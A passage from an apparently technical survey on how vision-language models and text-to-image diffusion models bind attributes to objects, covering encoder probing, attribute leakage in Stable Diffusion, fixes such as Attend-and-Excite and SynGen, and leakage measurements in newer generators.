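The language model can also compensate for an encoder's weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted self-attention in three VLMs that use CLIP. They found that CLIP supplies semantic information that the language model can readily use, and argue that the language model can make up for weaker visual features. A good final answer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder represented the image well, just as a poor one doesn't prove that the encoder failed.

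Conclusions also depend on the probe. Huang and colleagues recovered 14.3% of the binding information from CLS vectors with a linear probe and 48.5% from the same vectors with a deep network. In Singal's tests on DINOv3, the drop in probability from near to far patches was 0.19 with one kind of probe and 0.44 with another. A powerful probe can overstate what is available to a VLM, because it trains on many labelled examples of a single task, while the VLM usually gets only a question.

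In *Sophon* (2026), probes for direction reached 83 to 85% on CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and two other encoders. The paper locates the failure in the final step from the language model's vectors to its answer. Such similar results from very different encoders suggest that the probes may rely on something almost any encoder would preserve. Probing a randomly initialised encoder, as Uselis and colleagues did, would help test this.

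A probe may read information from an encoder that doesn't help answer the question. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 cases in which altering the image hardly affected Qwen3-VL's answer. Linear probes on the encoders of six VLMs could tell altered images from originals with 72 to 79% accuracy. The paper subtracts the share of answers that changed from the probe's accuracy to get a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and answer. But a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time, so the same subtraction would give a gap of roughly 0.4 for an encoder with no relevant information. A probe may also need only a trace of the alteration, such as blur, to detect that an image has changed, rather than the detail that would change the answer.

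## Attribute leakage in text-to-image diffusion models

Image generators face the binding problem in reverse, because they must give each object in a description the right features. Given the prompt "a red cat and a blue dog", a generator may draw a dog with red patches, or a blue cat next to a red dog. Researchers call it attribute leakage when an attribute requested for one object appears on another. Most work on its causes concerns Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022 that newer designs have replaced.

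### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, Stable Diffusion compresses an image into a small grid of vectors, adds random noise to it, and trains a network to predict that noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from a grid of pure noise. It predicts the noise, subtracts part of that prediction, and repeats, often for 50 steps. A decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels.

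The prompt affects each step through cross-attention, which works like attention in a language model except that the queries come from the patches of the noisy grid and the keys and values from the words of the prompt:

$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

The entry $M_{pw}$ is the share of patch $p$'s attention that goes to word $w$. Each patch's shares add up to one, so more attention to one word leaves less for the others. A word's shares across all patches form a picture called the word's attention map. In a good image of the example prompt, the maps for "red" and "cat" cover the same region, and those for "blue" and "dog" cover another.

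### Two ways for red to reach the dog

Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt with CLIP's text encoder, in which each word can attend only to earlier words. If a prompt mentions something red and then ends with "blue dog", the vector for "dog" can absorb "red" as well as "blue". An image patch that attends only to "dog" may therefore still receive some red. The other cause is overlap in cross-attention. If the map for "red" extends into the dog's region, the patches there copy red directly from the word "red".

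Suppose the value vector for "red" contains one unit of red, and a patch in the dog's region gives 60% of its attention to "dog".

| | Attention to "red" | Red in the vector for "dog" | Red that reaches the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 2% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Text encoder at fault | 2% | 0.4 | 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26 |
| Attention map at fault | 25% | 0 | 0.25 |

The two faults have almost the same effect on the patch, so a picture of a reddish dog isn't enough to tell which one occurred. Word order gives a clue. "Cat" comes before "blue", so its vector can't absorb "blue", and a blue cat is harder to attribute to that vector.

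Absorbing context is also useful. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attend-and-Excite* that "cat" in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" picks up "blue" during encoding, which helps the model draw the cat in the right colour. Ideally, the encoder would give each noun only its own attributes.

### Evidence for each cause

Certain words in a prompt easily provoke leakage. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on pairs of prompts. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced golden fish in all 12 images, while the control, "a fish and an ingot", produced none. Across six pairs, both objects had the same property in 97.2% of the test images and 15.2% of the controls. Nouns leaked too. Most images for "a zebra and a street" showed a zebra crossing on the street.

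The researchers chose words that suit both objects, so the 97.2% isn't an error rate for ordinary prompts. They could not inspect DALL-E 2, and left open whether the text encoder or the image generator was at fault. One result suggests the leak can involve meanings as well as words. A prompt for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, although it did not contain the word "crane".

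Researchers could examine the internals of Stable Diffusion. In *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Feng, He and colleagues (2022) encoded "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple". They then generated an image from the short prompt using the vectors its words had in the long one, with the same starting noise. The apple came out with a solid green region. The short prompt doesn't contain "green", so the vectors for its words must have carried the colour over from the long prompt. This experiment, a form of activation patching, shows directly that the text encoder can cause leakage.

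Feng and colleagues show an image in which the cross-attention map for "bird" also covered a bear's mouth, which came out shaped like a beak. But they also argue that misplaced maps matter little. In an image of a yellow kitchen, the map for "yellow" still covered part of the black and white floor after their fix, but the floor had no yellow in it. Each argument rests on a single image. Larger tests of the attention explanation came from attempts to fix the maps.

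Attributes may also leak by routes other than word vectors and cross-attention maps. Stable Diffusion's image patches attend to one another, so a dog patch could in principle copy red from a cat patch. Another possible route is the vector that marks the end of the prompt, which collects attributes from the whole prompt. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) cites work on this vector by Mun and colleagues.

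### Changing the word vectors

Feng and colleagues' own remedy, Structured Diffusion Guidance, has no training objective. It extracts the noun phrases from the prompt, here "a red cat" and "a blue dog", and encodes each separately. It leaves the attention map $M$ from the full prompt unchanged and averages the results over all versions of the values:

$$O = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(MV_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} MV_i\right)$$

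The vector for "dog" can't contain red in the version for "a blue dog". But each phrase replaces only its own words, so the version for "a red cat" keeps the full prompt's vector for "dog". With two phrases, two of the three versions use that vector, so the average keeps two-thirds of what "dog" absorbed from "a red cat".

The gains were small, as this would suggest. On ABC-6K, a set of captions with at least two colours each, people judged the new image to match the prompt better in 42.2% of comparisons and worse in 35.6%, excluding the 20% of image pairs that were most alike. Better colours accounted for only 14.1% of the wins, or about 6% of all comparisons. On prompts that joined two coloured objects with "and", the share of images with both objects in the right colours rose from 19.2% to 22.7%. Much of that gain came from drawing both objects more often. Among images that contained both,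 the share with correct colours rose from about 56% to 60%.

### Changing the attention maps

Attend-and-Excite addresses a different failure, in which the model leaves out one of the objects. For each noun $s$, the method finds the highest value in its smoothed attention map $A_s$, and penalises the noun whose peak is lowest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\left(1 - \max A_s\right), \qquad z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$$

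If the highest attention value is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the loss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and depends only on "dog". The update changes the noisy grid so that some patch attends more to "dog", and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The update runs only during the first half of the 50 steps, because the later steps don't move objects.

In a study with 65 people, Attend-and-Excite received 77% of the votes on prompts with two coloured objects, compared with 6% for plain Stable Diffusion. It also raised the similarity between the prompt and automatic captions of the images from 0.765 to 0.811. The votes are better evidence, because the similarity was computed with CLIP, which is largely insensitive to swapped colours. Chefer and colleagues expected the method to improve binding only indirectly, because when it makes a missing dog appear, the dog can also take on the colour given in the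 prompt.

SynGen, the method that Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, works on binding directly. A parser finds the pairs of modifier and noun, here (red, cat) and (blue, dog). The loss then pulls the two maps in each pair together and pushes them away from the maps of unrelated words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(m,n)} \text{dist}(A_m, A_n) \;-\; \sum_{(m,n)} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{\text{dist}(A_m, A_u) + \text{dist}(A_u, A_n)}{2}$$

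Here $U$ is the set of words outside the pair's own phrase. The distance is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical maps. Suppose an image has only a left and a right half, and the map for "cat" is (0.9, 0.1). The distance to a map for "red" is 0.44 if that map is (0.5, 0.5) and 0.04 if it is (0.8, 0.2). Like Attend-and-Excite, SynGen updates the noisy grid during the first 25 of 50 steps. Updating during fewer steps didn't correct the binding well, and updating during more blurred the images.

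Human raters compared all these methods on three sets of prompts. The table shows the share of attributes that appeared on an unrelated object:

| Method | Simple prompts with one or two colours | Prompts with several unusual modifiers | ABC-6K captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 68.6% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Structured Diffusion Guidance | 67.6% | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 63.8% | 31.6% | 26.4% |
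| SynGen | 23.8% | 19.5% | 14.4% |

The simple prompts have the highest rates, probably because most of them give a colour to only one object. In "a frog and a brown apple", the frog has no requested colour to compete with the brown.

The raters also counted attributes that appeared on the correct object, and one attribute can count as both correct and leaked. On the simple prompts, Attend-and-Excite raised the share of correct attributes from 59% to 82% but reduced leakage by only five points, so it helped the model draw the right colour in the right place but did little to stop that colour from also appearing elsewhere. Structured Diffusion Guidance, which changes only the word vectors, made no clear difference in this independent test.

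SynGen's results are the best evidence that overlapping attention maps cause leakage. The method removed about two-thirds of the leakage on simple prompts and about half on ABC-6K without changing the text encoder. The remaining leakage could come from the word vectors or from overlap that SynGen doesn't remove. The weak results of Structured Diffusion Guidance don't rule out the text encoder as a cause, because the method leaves most of the contamination in those vectors.

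### How diffusion transformers arrange objects

Newer generators replace Stable Diffusion's network with a diffusion transformer, and many use a larger text encoder, such as T5. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". These models still use separate cross-attention. One version received T5's word vectors, another received a fixed random vector for each word plus a code for its position in the prompt, and a third received the random vectors without the position code.

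| Text input | Colours on the right shapes | Objects in the right relation | Right relation after adding "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.0% | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| Random vectors with positions | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Random vectors without positions | 41.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |

In the last row, the prompt is only a bag of words. The model drew the right colours and the right shapes about 86 to 90% of the time each, but combined them correctly only about half as often, and then put the two objects in the right order about half the time.

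With random vectors and positions, the model uses two attention heads in sequence. The first reads the relation words and marks the part of the grid where the first object should go. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top and fades smoothly. The second head uses this mark to retrieve the matching shape word. Disabling the first head's attention to the relation words lowered accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. Disabling the second head's attention to the shape words lowered accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%.

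The T5 model does something quite different. Hiding the relation words from it had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by about 50%. T5 has already mixed the whole sentence into that word's vector, which the researchers approximate as a sum:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape 2}} \approx V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{colour 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}}$$

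This sum explains 73% of the variance in the vector. To test it, they edited the vector for "square" in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

The edit shows that a generator can depend on information that a noun's vector has picked up from the rest of the prompt, just as the vector for "dog" can pick up "red". It also explains why adding "the" did so much harm, since any change to the sentence changes the noun's vector. But the extra word harmed only the relation. The T5 model put colours on the right shapes 89.4% of the time with the extra word, slightly more than without it. The researchers did not test colour leakage between objects. They found a few similar heads in PixArt-Sigma, a larger pre-trained model, but it placed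 objects poorly, with nontrivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 object pairs.

### One attention stream for text and image

Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 puts the prompt, an optional reference image and the noisy image into one sequence, where every token can attend to every other, so it has no separate cross-attention. In Stable Diffusion the word vectors stay the same while the image forms, but every layer of FLUX.2 updates its word vectors, and they can take in information from images.

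*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) traces how FLUX.2 uses a reference image. The instructions never specified the property being tested. For colour, for example, the researchers gave the model a solid block of colour and asked it to draw a chair "in this color". In one experiment, they blocked either the text tokens or the generated image from attending to the reference. In another, they copied the text tokens' vectors from one edit into a second edit with a different reference. A VLM judged the images.

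| Property of the reference | Lost when text can't attend to the reference | Lost when the generated image can't | Carried over by copying all text tokens | Carried over by copying only padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86.2% | 13.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Style | 97.3% | 16.4% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| A person's identity | 45.6% | 76.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Colour and style therefore pass mainly through the text tokens, and mostly through the padding, the filler tokens that bring every prompt to a standard length. Copying only the words of the instruction carried colour over in 0.4% of cases. Identity passes more directly from the reference to the image. However, identity was still lost in 45.6% of cases when the text route was blocked, so the researchers' claim that blocking it "barely changes" identity is too strong.

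Padding tokens can carry meaning in older models too. Feng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion kept the general layout and content of an image when they gave it only the first padding vector after the prompt.

It is uncertain how this affects leakage. Padding doesn't belong to any word, so if two reference colours were stored there, the model would need some other signal to match each colour to its object. Ge and colleagues' colour tests used one colour and one object at a time, so they could not show whether two colours would mix.

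### Leakage in recent generators

The best recent measurements concern people, not cats and dogs. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, took 508 photographs of two to four people and asked six generators to reconstruct each from separate reference pictures of the people, a picture of the background and a prompt of 474 words on average. They compared each generated person with every real one and corrected for how alike the real people already were:

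$$\Delta[i,j] = S_{\text{generated}}[i,j] - S_{\text{real}}[i,j]$$

If the clothes of two real people have a similarity of 0.5, and the generated version of the first person's clothes has a similarity of 0.8 to the second person's, then $\Delta$ is 0.3. The generated person counts as confused with someone else if $\Delta$ is above a threshold set from human judgements.

| Generator | Appearance confused | Face confused | Expression confused |
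|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 3.4% | 13.1% | 4.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 12.8% | 6.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 5.7% | 36.1% | 6.0% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | 16.2% | 15.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 37.5% | 36.2% | 29.8% |
| OmniGen2 | 34.5% | 30.7% | 32.9% |

Faces and appearance, such as clothing, come from the reference pictures, while the prompt specifies the expression. Expression is therefore most like the cat and dog example, and the three closed models confused people's expressions in only 5 to 7% of cases. A low confusion rate doesn't always mean good binding. HunyuanImage rarely gave someone another person's face, but 45.6% of its faces no longer matched the right person and didn't resemble anyone else in the scene either.

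*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) examines a newer form of leakage, in which words that the generator writes inside the picture, on a sign for example, affect the rest of the scene. Across 60 test goals, the leakage rate was 98.3% for GPT-Image-2 and 78.3% for Z-Image-Turbo, where a goal counted as leaked if at least one of six attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 50% per attempt would give a leakage rate of 98.4%, and a success rate of about 22% would give 78%.

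Neither benchmark measures how often these generators fail on a plain prompt such as "a red cat and a blue dog". The *MultiBind* results suggest that the best closed models seldom mix up attributes, even with far longer instructions, but that some open models still often do.

### Drawing compared with reading

Attention can mix the features of different objects both when a VLM reads an image and when a diffusion model generates one. A VLM can keep the objects apart by their positions in the image. In a diffusion model, the image patches attend to the words of the prompt, and at the first step there are no objects to locate. The model has to turn the prompt's grammar, which determines what belongs together, into positions on the canvas. The marks that Wang and colleagues found in their random-vector model do this, and a later head uses them much as a VLM uses position IDs.

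Errors also look different in VLMs and generators. A VLM asked for a dog's colour usually names one colour, so an error replaces the right answer. A generator can draw a blue dog with red ears, which is why raters could count the same attribute as both correct and leaked. It can also leak red onto a dog whose colour the prompt never mentioned, whereas a VLM would have an actual colour in the image to report.
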